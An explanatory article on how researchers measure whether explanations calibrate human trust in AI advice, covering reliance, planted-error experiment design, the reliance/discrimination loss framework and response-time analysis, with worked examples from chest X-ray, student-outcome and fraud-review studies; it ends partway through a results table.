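# Measuring whether explanations calibrate human trust in AI: response time, error detection and overrides

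## What calibrated trust is and why it is tested by behaviour

Calibrated trust in an AI model is trust that matches what the model can do. Researchers study it mainly in settings where a model advises and a person decides. For example, a clinician reads a chest X-ray alongside a model's diagnosis of pneumonia. A heat map colours the X-ray most brightly in the areas that influenced the diagnosis most. The clinician examines the heat map and the lungs, then enters a decision.

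The diagnosis is the *advice*, meaning the model's output as the clinician sees it. The heat map is the *explanation*, meaning information shown alongside the advice to indicate why the model gave it. The *ground truth* is whether the patient really has pneumonia, which the clinician does not know when deciding but a researcher must know to judge the decision. An *override* is a final decision that departs from the advice, as when the clinician enters "no pneumonia".

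Developers add the heat map hoping it will help the clinician follow the diagnosis when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Colour on a cloudy patch at the base of one lung is a reason to accept a diagnosis of pneumonia, while colour on a metal marker in the corner of the film is a reason to doubt it, because the marker is not a sign of the disease. Experiments are needed to test whether people use explanations this way, and they must distinguish between several similar-sounding ideas.

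### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's (2004) review of work on automated systems, *Trust in Automation*, which defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is needed only when both conditions hold. A clinician who already has a conclusive laboratory result doesn't need to trust the model, and neither does someone who loses nothing if the diagnosis is wrong.

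Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, though some writers had treated it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and others as the risky act itself. They chose the attitude because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether a person acts on that attitude. In the scheme they borrowed from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes too much effort.

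*Reliance* is the behaviour of following an AI's advice, whatever the attitude behind it. A clinician with forty films left to read may accept a model's diagnosis without trusting the model. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers had no agreed definition of appropriate trust and often confused it with appropriate reliance.

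*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes trustworthiness as the property of a system that justifies trusting it. People can distrust an excellent model and trust a poor one, because culture, temperament and perceived risk also affect trust. Lee and See divide the information people can base trust on into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An accuracy figure is information about performance and a heat map is information about process, so they give a clinician different grounds for trust.

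That ground is useful only if the clinician learns something from it. *Comprehension* is knowing how the model reaches its outputs well enough to predict its behaviour and errors. A clinician who learns that the model relies on scanner markings can expect errors on films from another hospital. Comprehension may well lower trust, and a person can behave correctly without it, so comprehension and trust need separate evidence.

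### Calibration on average and case by case

Lee and See picture calibration as a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Points above it represent overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, and points below it represent distrust, where trust falls short. They also define *resolution* as how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Resolution is poor if a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, rather than its long-run level.

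This last property matters a great deal when advice concerns separate cases. Suppose a model judges whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia from an X-ray, and is right on 80. A clinician who believes the model is right about 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated to its average, but that belief doesn't help identify the 20 wrong diagnoses. If the clinician overrides 20 diagnoses at random, about 16 of them will have been right and only about 4 wrong. That leaves about 68 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 that come from accepting everything. A colleague who also overrides 20, but picks exactly the wrong ones, gets all 100 right. Both clinicians have the same belief about the model's accuracy and follow its advice equally often.

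Even someone who knows how accurate a model is overall can find it hard to decide whether to trust a particular prediction. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed lay people in the United Kingdom a panel of information about images of skin lesions. The panel included a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a heat map with an expert's outline of the lesion, and a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data. In one example, the melanoma score was 98 and the heat map overlapped the expert's outline by 90 percent, both of which suggest a confident and sensible prediction. But the reliability score was only 11, which suggests that the image did not closely resemble the training data.

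The AI literature often calls calibrated trust *warranted* trust, and *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) treats the two as equivalent. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, give a stricter definition, in which the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Someone who trusts every computer to the same degree will eventually use one that deserves that much trust, but the match would be luck and wouldn't meet this definition. Researchers therefore usually test for calibrated trust by varying how trustworthy the system is and measuring whether reliance changes with it.

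Each single decision then falls into one of four outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The advice is right | Well-placed reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Well-placed rejection |

Over-reliance takes two forms, which Ventura and colleagues describe as errors of commission and omission. An error of commission occurs when a clinician treats a patient for pneumonia because the model wrongly flagged it. An error of omission occurs when the clinician misses a real pneumonia because the model did not flag it. Researchers can easily overlook errors of omission in a study because a screen with no warning hardly looks like advice.

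The table also shows why the aim cannot be to raise or lower trust across the board. A clinician can avoid under-reliance by accepting all advice, or over-reliance by rejecting all of it. Visser and colleagues argue that lowering trust would reduce over-reliance, but would also reduce reliance on correct advice. The person needs to be able to spot reasons not to rely on advice when such reasons exist.

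A researcher can fill in the table only if they know the ground truth, and Benk and Sokol think the field has forgotten how restrictive that is. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. In the table, this counts as correct advice that the hiker was right to follow. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a standard for problems with known options and checkable answers, but object to using it where the goal itself is unsettled. Their objection applies little to the chest X-ray, since the patient either has pneumonia or does not, but much more to the question of how aggressively to treat a frail ninety-year-old.

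### From automated plants to explainable AI

These ideas predate modern AI and come from research on pilots, ships' crews and industrial plant operators who supervised machines. Lee and See open their review with examples of too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even as it flew their Airbus A320 into the ground. The crew of the ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

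*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces calibrated trust to Muir's 1987 work on trust in decision aids, and summarises it as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Lee and Moray (1994) studied operators who controlled a pasteurisation process with performance bonuses at stake, and reported that operators did not use the automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. So an expert and a novice who trust a system equally can rely on it differently, because they may trust themselves to different degrees.

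In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two failures. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and often blamed designers for setting the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault was. If one film in a thousand shows a certain tumour, even a good detector with a low threshold will raise mostly false alarms, and its users will learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, *abuse*, for automation that designers and managers introduce without regard for its effect on the people who work with it.

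The step from plants to AI advice changed the problem in one important respect. A plant operator can watch a controller for hours and mostly decides whether to leave it running. The clinician receives a fresh output for each patient, often with no feedback on the last one, and has to judge it on the spot. Explainable AI, the research field that develops methods for showing why a model produced an output, promises help with exactly that judgement. Its main kinds of explanation are these:

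- A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an image or the words of a text that most influenced the output.
- A list of weighted features shows how much each input, such as age or temperature, pushed the output up or down.
- Similar cases are earlier examples that resemble the present one, along with their known answers.
- A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the extra income that would have turned a refused loan into an approved one.
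- A rule or a short decision tree lays out the model's procedure, or a simplified approximation of it.
- A written reason gives grounds for the output in ordinary sentences, which a language model can generate together with its answer.

A confidence score is a borderline case of an explanation because it indicates how confident the model is but not why. Many displays combine confidence scores with explanations.

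A good heat map should make a correct diagnosis easier to accept and a wrong one easier to catch. If it shows that the model relies on metal markers, trust should fall. Much of the early work on explanation methods overlooked the need to expose errors. According to Visser and colleagues, many studies assumed, openly or tacitly, that explanations increase trust, and treated the increase as a benefit. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) argues that explanations should align the user's trust with the robot's real capabilities, and that more trust is appropriate only if the robot deserves it.

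### Why a rise in reported trust proves little

Suppose a hospital adds heat maps to its X-ray software, and the clinicians' average answer to "How much do you trust this system?" rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. This is probably good news if the model is right on 95 percent of films and the staff had been ignoring it, but if the model is right on only 60 percent, the heat maps may have made the hospital more dangerous. The questionnaire result is the same in both cases. For this reason, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) excluded from their survey, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, any study that compared trust with and without an explanation but didn't relate it to the system's ability. This and their other criteria left 96 of more than 1,000 papers.

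Knowing the model's accuracy is necessary, but not enough to make a questionnaire a full measure of calibration. Comparing trust ratings with accuracy requires a common scale, and nothing fixes which rating corresponds to being right 80 percent of the time. A single rating of the whole system also doesn't measure trust in individual cases, which is where the two clinicians with their 20 overrides differed. And people's answers often agree only weakly with their later behaviour.

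Measuring decisions avoids the problem of scale. Each piece of advice is right or wrong and each decision follows it or doesn't, so a researcher can count the results. But behaviour shows only reliance directly, and trust has to be inferred from it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of 30 measures, describes trust as not directly observable and notes that people sometimes take a risk as a gamble, without trust. This hardly matters for the patient, whose treatment depends on the decision, but it is important to a researcher who wants to know why an explanation worked. That is one reason to look at more than the final answer.

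### Three behavioural measures

Response time is the time from when the advice appears to the final decision, unless a study defines it otherwise. Researchers can use it to examine whether people give more scrutiny to advice that deserves more doubt. A clinician who accepts every diagnosis within a second has no time to compare the heat map with the lungs. Long times are harder to interpret, because a person may be weighing the advice or just reading a long explanation.

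Error detection is a person's ability to tell when a particular piece of AI advice is unsafe to follow. The problem may be an unusual input, such as a child's X-ray given to a model trained only on adults' X-rays, or a wrong output on an ordinary X-ray. To test error detection, experimenters need to mix cases where they know the advice is wrong with cases where they know it is right, because someone who is suspicious of everything will also catch every error. A person who notices a problem may still not act on it. For example, a clinician may doubt a diagnosis and sign it anyway.

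The correctness of overrides is whether people reach the right answer when they depart from the advice. A simple count of overrides cannot measure this, because a clinician who stubbornly rejects good advice can have the same count as one who spots bad advice. Overriding wrong advice can still lead to a wrong answer when there are more than two possible diagnoses. For example, a clinician may rightly reject "pneumonia" but enter "heart failure" when the patient has a tumour.

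## Building a test with known model errors

To count over-reliance or correct overrides, a researcher has to know which pieces of advice are wrong before anyone sees them. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux) surveyed the methods in use and found no standard protocol for such experiments. Researchers often don't build their definition of trust into the design, which makes their results hard to interpret and compare. Each of the choices below can affect the result.

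### Cases and planted errors

The researcher starts with cases whose correct answers are known. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, used a dataset that recorded whether Portuguese university students graduated or dropped out. Participants imagined working in a student support office and predicted each student's outcome.

The cases also need the right difficulty. Participants can do well by accepting everything if the model is far better than they are, or by ignoring it if it is far worse. Spillner and colleagues piloted their task with a small group, who got about 70 percent right. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and tested them on 90 students. They averaged 47 percent, about the same as guessing, so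 they had good reason to want advice.

Next the researcher decides how often the advice is wrong. A *planted error* is a case where the researcher knows the advice is wrong or has made it wrong. Planting is often necessary because good models make too few mistakes. Real models were right on more than 95 percent of the student cases, so a participant who saw 15 cases would probably have seen at most one error. Spillner and colleagues therefore simulated a model that was wrong on 4 of the 15, an accuracy of 73 percent.

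Simulation can remove the connection between a model's errors and its explanations, however. When a real model relies on a metal marker in an X-ray, that reliance produces both the wrong diagnosis and a heat map that reveals the cause. Spillner and colleagues chose their errors at random and generated the explanations with a separate set of rules, so, as they acknowledge, the explanations could not expose any systematic weakness in the model. If explanations fail to help in such a study, that is only weak evidence that explanations of a real model would also fail.

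The type and order of the errors matter too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants judged whether tutors had praised students effectively. The AI was wrong on 4 of every 20 cases, with three false negatives (a "no" where the right answer was "yes") and one false positive. The researchers made the first five suggestions correct so that early errors would not destroy confidence, which left all 4 errors in the remaining 15 cases. This order probably encourages over-reliance.

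Finally, a test needs enough cases where the advice is right. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used five AI-written drafts, three with planted errors and two without. With only two sound drafts, a participant's under-reliance could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A design this small can compare groups, but it gives only a rough measure of any individual's under-reliance.

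### Comparison groups

To measure the effect of an explanation, the researcher randomly assigns participants to see the advice with or without the explanation. Everything else should stay the same. A third group that gets no advice shows how well people do alone, but it can't replace the group that sees advice without explanations.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise an experiment in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, either unaided or with a model's predictions and explanations. The anaesthetists did better with the model, but the predictions alone might have produced the whole improvement.

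A placebo group can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. Its members see something that looks like an explanation but carries no useful information, such as a list of randomly chosen features. If they do as well as people who see the real explanation, the content of that explanation probably made no difference.

### One step or two

In a *one-step procedure*, the advice appears with the case. In a *two-step procedure*, the person records a first answer, then sees the advice and gives a final answer.

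The two-step procedure shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. If a clinician in a one-step study enters "pneumonia" after the model does, the researcher can't tell whether the clinician followed the model or would have given that answer anyway. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that rates of agreement and switching do not show whether the advice deserved to be followed.

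When a study has no first answers, a control group can partly replace them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares, case by case, the answers of people with and without advice. Suppose 40 percent of the control group choose the answer the model recommends, and 70 percent of people who see the recommendation do. The advice raised agreement by 30 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the estimated acceptance rate is 50 percent. This estimate applies only to the group, and it fails when the whole control group already agrees with the model, because agreement can't rise any further.

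The drawback of the two-step procedure is that asking for a first answer may change the final one. Some researchers recommend it for that reason, hoping that people who have already thought about the case will resist bad advice. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos supported this idea.

Spillner and colleagues found the opposite. They recruited 300 people, 298 of whom finished, and divided them into one-step and two-step groups, each with or without explanations. The explanations listed the three facts about a student that pointed most strongly towards the prediction. People in the two-step groups accepted wrong advice significantly more often, whether or not they saw explanations. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance.

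Participants also rated their trust in the system on a five-point scale. Average trust was higher with explanations than without in the two-step groups (3.34 versus 3.20), but lower in the one-step groups (3.09 versus 3.25). If the researchers had used only one procedure, their conclusion about whether explanations raise trust would have depended on which one they chose.

Reported trust also predicted behaviour poorly. Its correlation was only 0.25 both with how often people agreed with the advice and with switching after a disagreement, so it accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in each. The two behavioural measures correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.70.

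It isn't clear why the two-step procedure helped in one experiment and hurt in another. Low stakes may not explain the difference. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study had no money at stake and made imaginary decisions, but careless participants in the two-step groups could have kept their first answers, which would have lowered over-reliance. For now, it is safest to test an explanation under the procedure that people will use at work.

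### Incentives and feedback

Online participants lose nothing when they make a bad decision about an imaginary case, so many researchers pay for good decisions. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by paid online workers. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus and 41 mentioned only a basic payment. Only 12 discussed how the incentives might have affected the results. The few experiments that varied the stakes had mixed results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, and another found that the amount at stake did not affect trust, at least within the small range it used.

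Payment also defines what counts as a good decision. One scheme in the review paid five cents for a correct final prediction and deducted two for a wrong one. It penalised false positives and false negatives equally, so it would poorly represent a clinic where missing a tumour is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

The researcher must also decide whether to tell participants the right answer after each case, which Jones and colleagues show can matter a great deal. Their participants discussed five questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth tested how much people relied on a model with that record.

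With feedback, participants accepted a consistently right model's position 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong model's position 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, they accepted the right model's position 38 percent of the time and the wrong model's 48 percent, so they did not learn whether their model was right or wrong.

In a study without feedback, participants have little besides the explanation to help them judge the model's answers. In a study with feedback, they also learn from the results, so the measured effect combines that learning with the effect of the explanation. Both designs are valid, but the choice should match the workplace. For example, a study without feedback better reflects the work of clinicians who rarely learn how their patients fared.

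### An invented example

The invented example below provides the numbers for all three measures. Two groups judge the same 100 X-rays for pneumonia in a two-step procedure. One group sees only the model's diagnosis, and the other also sees a heat map. The answer is always yes or no, and the model is right on 80 of the X-rays. All figures are for a typical member of each group.

First answers are the same in both groups. They are right on 58 of the 80 X-rays where the advice is right and on 12 of the 20 where it is wrong, or 70 in all. Since there are only two possible answers, the first answer differs from the advice on the 22 X-rays where only the advice is right and the 12 where only the person is right, which makes 34 disagreements. Nobody changes an answer that matches the advice.

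| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer and advice both right (58 cases): final answer right | 58 | 58 |
| First answer wrong, advice right (22 cases): switches to the advice | 11 | 17 |
| First answer right, advice wrong (12 cases): keeps the first answer | 9 | 5 |
| First answer and advice both wrong (8 cases): final answer right | 0 | 0 |
| Final score out of 100 | 78 | 80 |

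Someone who always followed the model would score 80. Someone who chose perfectly between their own answer and the model's would score 58 + 22 + 12 = 92. Neither could get the remaining 8 cases right, because both answers are wrong.

The explanations raised the score by two points, but people who saw them did no better than someone who accepted every diagnosis. They gained six cases by switching to correct advice and lost four by abandoning correct answers.

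### Three ways of matching trust to ability

Researchers need a rule for deciding whether trust or reliance fits the model. In their survey, Wischnewski and colleagues found three.

The most common test compares a more reliable system with a less reliable one. Some researchers give different groups systems that are right 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, while others change the reliability of one system during the session. If people trust the more reliable system more, the researchers conclude that their trust is calibrated.

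This comparison shows only whether people rank the systems correctly. Suppose two models are right on 90 and 60 percent of cases, and people expect them to be right on 99 and 85 percent. They rank the models correctly but overestimate both. The gap between the two levels of trust doesn't show the overestimate, because it would be the same if both levels were 20 points lower. For example, in Jones and colleagues' experiment with feedback, participants relied far more on the model that had always been right, as they should have, but a model that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still persuaded them about a fifth of the time.

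Other researchers measure trust at several levels of reliability and correlate the two. This uses more information than comparing two systems, and it shows whether trust rises and falls with reliability. But the correlation stays the same if everyone's trust goes up by 20 points. It also doesn't show whether trust changes by the right amount, since people who overreact to every change in reliability can still produce a high correlation.

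The remaining approach measures how far behaviour departs from ideal behaviour, and Wischnewski and colleagues found it in 18 of the 96 papers they reviewed. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images. They could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for both speed and accuracy. The researchers could use the aid's reliability and the scoring rule to calculate how many images a participant should hand over. In one condition, handing over 18 counted as over-trust and handing over 10 as under-trust.

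Only this approach can show over-trust directly, but the researcher has to define the ideal, which means assigning a value to each outcome. Like any behavioural measure, it also shows reliance rather than trust.

All three approaches assume that the researcher knows the system's ability, but ability can be measured in several ways. The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues used six indicators of trustworthiness, including the accuracy announced for the whole system and four measures calculated from the cases each participant saw: accuracy, precision (the share of melanoma warnings that were right), recall (the share of melanomas that the model caught) and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

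The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 418 people. Each person rated 15 predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, but did not decide whether to follow them. The introduction had five versions, including one with no example predictions and one warning that small changes to an image, such as blurring, could greatly change the prediction. The model's performance also varied across five sets of cases. The 10% of participants who best estimated the model's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus, so the payment favoured neither high nor low trust.

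Average trust in the predictions was 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. This did not differ significantly from the model's accuracy on the cases that people had seen, but it did differ from the other five indicators. Scores on a general trust questionnaire were closest to recall. So whether the same people looked calibrated depended on how trust was measured and which indicator it was compared with. Ventura and colleagues suspect that the matches were coincidental.

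The warning about limitations had some effect on ratings of individual predictions, compared with an introduction without examples, but trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in how far trust in the predictions was from the indicators, and the introduction explained about 3 percent more. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how well the model performed.

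Some of that effect may be arithmetic, however. A person who gives every prediction a 70 will be 5 points off on a set where the model scores 65 and 15 points off on a set where it scores 85, even if they notice no difference between the sets. The set of cases explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the raw trust ratings. Researchers comparing explanations should therefore show every group the same mix of cases.

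### Two ways to lose points

A person may fall short of ideal behaviour by following the AI's advice too often or too rarely, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Measuring only the distance from ideal behaviour doesn't distinguish these two losses. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates them.

They define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements where the person's final answer matches the model's. Cases where the person's first answer already matches the advice do not count, because there is nothing to choose between. In the invented example, people without explanations follow the advice in 11 + 3 = 14 of 34 disagreements, or 41 percent. People with explanations follow it in 17 + 7 = 24, or 71 percent. Ideally, people would follow it only in the 22 cases where it is right, or 65 percent.

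The framework then compares four scores:

- The *baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping the first answer (70) or always following the model (80). Here it is 80.
- The *benchmark* is the score of a perfectly rational person who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers. Here it is 92.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best possible score for someone with the same reliance level as the real participant.
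- The last is the participant's actual score.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 12 points, is the most that a person and a model can gain by working together. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of this gap:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

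If the people without explanations followed the advice in only 14 disagreements but chose those 14 perfectly, they would switch to right advice 14 times and keep all 12 of their right answers, for a score of 58 + 14 + 12 = 84. They therefore lose 92 − 84 = 8 points by following the advice too rarely and 84 − 78 = 6 points by choosing the wrong cases.

People with explanations follow the advice in 24 disagreements, but it is right in only 22. Even if they chose perfectly when to follow it, they would accept wrong advice twice and score 58 + 22 + 10 = 90. They lose 2 points by following the advice slightly too often and 10 by following it in the wrong cases.

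| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance level | 41% | 71% |
| Best score at that reliance level | 84 | 90 |
| Actual score | 78 | 80 |
| Points lost to reliance (share of the gap) | 8 (0.67) | 2 (0.17) |
| Points lost to discrimination (share of the gap) | 6 (0.50) | 10 (0.83) |

So the explanations brought the amount of reliance close to the ideal but made people worse at choosing when to rely on the model. Someone who followed the advice in 14 disagreements picked at random would score about 74 on average, and the group without explanations beat that by about four points. Someone who followed it in 24 picked at random would score about 77, and the group with explanations beat that by about three. The group with explanations scored higher only because it followed a fairly good model more often.

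The same thing can happen with real participants. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right in 75 percent of cases. Some participants saw only overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, explanations, or both. Participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8 percent of cases with overall advice alone and 66.9 percent with both additions. But the additions changed only how often people followed the advice and did not detectably help them catch its errors. Even the best group scored below the 75 percent it would have reached by accepting all the advice.

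Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was much better at the task. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even ideal decision-makers would have gained almost nothing by adding their own judgement, and no explanation could have made the team much better than the model alone. The researchers could have learned this from people's unaided answers before testing any explanations.

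In the second, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with a model about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led to over-reliance. People did rely on the model too much, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the model on the wrong questions, which suggests that telling people to trust it less would not have helped much.

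In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. People in the two-step procedure had a lower reliance loss than those in the one-step procedure, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Recording a first answer seems to have helped them follow the advice about as often as they should, but doesn't seem to have helped them judge when to follow it.

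The benchmark of 92 in the invented example assumes that a rational person could always tell which answer was right. But some X-rays may contain no clue to the model's error, which would make part of the discrimination loss unavoidable. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more cautious benchmark, based on which source does better in each group of similar cases. The framework assumes that the final answer is either the person's first answer or the model's, so it doesn't fit a clinician who rejects both and thinks of a third diagnosis. It also can't show whether people misjudged the model or themselves.

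### How realistic conditions change the conclusion

Two experiments on credit-card fraud show how much these design choices matter. In both, the same three professional analysts reviewed transactions from the same online retailer, with the same kind of explanations. They reviewed only transactions on which the retailer's model was uncertain.

The first experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) used transactions selected so that half were fraudulent. Analysts accepted or rejected each one. They were right on 62 percent when they saw only the transaction data, but on 51 percent when they also saw the model's risk score. With explanations of the score, accuracy was between 57 and 60 percent, depending on the explanation method. The score appeared to have lowered accuracy and the explanations to have restored most of it, but the improvement over the score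 alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15 percent, let analysts pass suspicious transactions to a senior colleague, and increased the number of transactions per condition to 500. They also added two placebo conditions, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of an internet address.

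Amarasinghe and colleagues also changed the measure of success from accuracy to the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. At a fraud rate of 15 percent, an analyst who approved everything would be right on about 85 percent of transactions but catch no fraud. After consulting the analysts, they set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the transaction. They set the cost of blocking an honest customer at 0.8 times the value, to cover a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing future business worth three times as much.

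| | Accuracy | Revenue lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction data only | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and model score | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and real explanations (three methods) | 80.9–83.2% | 9.7–11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 9.7% |

This time the score improved accuracy, and adding explanations did not measurably improve it further. The method with the highest accuracy also had the highest revenue loss, because analysts who used it blocked fewer honest customers but missed more fraud than they did with the score alone. The real explanations did no better than the placebos, but they made analysts more confident. Analysts were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27 to 36 percent with real explanations.

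The second experiment is better evidence about the analysts' real work, but Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several parts of the design at once, so it is unclear which change made the difference. With only three analysts, they could not assign people to separate groups. All three saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

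## What response time shows about trust

In the invented example, heat maps led people to follow the advice more often without making them better at choosing when to follow it. The final answers don't show why. People may have studied each heat map and drawn the wrong conclusion, or they may have glanced at it and felt reassured. Response times offer some evidence about which happened. They are easy to collect, because the software that displays the advice can also record when people click, but they are hard to interpret.

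### What the clock covers

A clinician's response time includes reading the AI's diagnosis and heat map, checking them against the film, deciding, and entering the decision. Only the checking and deciding have much to do with trust, but the researcher gets a single number for all four.

Measured response time also depends on when timing starts. In a two-step procedure, it usually starts when the advice appears, after the person has studied the case. In a one-step procedure, the case and the advice appear together, so the same 12 seconds includes a first look at the film. Some researchers time the whole diagnostic process.

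*Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes two response-time measures that researchers interpret in opposite ways. When they time how long a person takes to accept or reject a recommendation, they usually read a fast answer as trust and a slow one as doubt. When they time how long a person takes to react to an alarm on a task the automation was handling, they take a slow reaction to mean that the person trusted the automation too much and had stopped watching. The review calls the evidence for this second interpretation mixed. Another review, *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, adds that people who trust a system usually respond faster on other tasks they are doing at the same time.

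When a model gives advice on separate cases, the relevant response time is how long a person takes to accept or reject each piece of advice, but a fast acceptance can mean several things. A clinician who quickly accepts a diagnosis of pneumonia may understand the model well enough to see at once that the heat map highlights the right part of the lung. Alternatively, the clinician may accept every diagnosis without looking, or the pneumonia may be so obvious that nobody would need longer. A slow response can also have several causes, including careful checking, confusion, a long explanation or a phone call.

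### Comparing wrong advice with right advice

The extra time people take on wrong advice compared with right advice is more informative than their average time, which can't separate these possibilities. People don't know which diagnoses are wrong, but they should hesitate and look again if something about a diagnosis or its heat map looks odd. Someone who accepts everything will take about as long on wrong advice as on right advice.

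Suppose the two groups in the invented example have these median times, measured from the appearance of the advice to the final answer:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice | 12 s | 15 s |
| Wrong advice | 16 s | 15.5 s |
| Extra time on wrong advice | 4 s | 0.5 s |

If reading a heat map took 3 seconds and changed nothing else, the medians with explanations would be 15 seconds on correct advice and 19 on wrong advice, and the difference would still be 4 seconds. But the group with heat maps took only 15.5 seconds on wrong advice, so most of the extra scrutiny has gone. This fits their decisions. When the advice was wrong, they kept only 5 of their 12 right answers, while the group without heat maps kept 9. The overall median would hide the problem, because it would show people with heat maps taking perhaps two or three seconds longer per film,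 which a developer could easily present as greater care.

However, part of the 4-second difference may come from people noticing disagreement rather than errors. Wrong advice contradicts the person's first answer more often than right advice does (12 of 20 cases versus 22 of 80), and people slow down when a machine contradicts them. Suppose they take an average of 10 seconds when the advice matches their first answer and 18 seconds when it doesn't, whether or not the advice is right. They would then average 12.2 seconds on right advice and 14.8 on wrong advice, a difference of 2.6 seconds, even if they noticed only that the model disagreed with them.

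Slowing down at a disagreement is sensible, but it reflects the person's existing opinion of the film rather than anything the explanation revealed. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a researcher can look only at the disagreements and compare response times on the 22 where the advice is right with those on the 12 where it is wrong. The 8 films on which the person and the model make the same mistake should be examined separately, because no disagreement prompts the person to look again.

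Difficulty can also create a false difference in response time between right and wrong advice. Models often fail on films that are hard for everyone, and people take longer over hard films whatever the advice. Researchers can avoid this by showing the same film with right advice to some people and wrong advice to others.

Researchers based mainly at Johns Hopkins University ran a chest X-ray experiment, published in 2024, with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician reviewed eight cases, opening the film before seeing simulated advice, which was right on six cases and wrong on two. One group saw boxes drawn around the parts of the film that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical film of the same condition for comparison. The physicians could accept, edit or reject the advice.

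| | Boxes on the film | Comparison film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean time, right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Mean time, wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |
| Correct diagnoses, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

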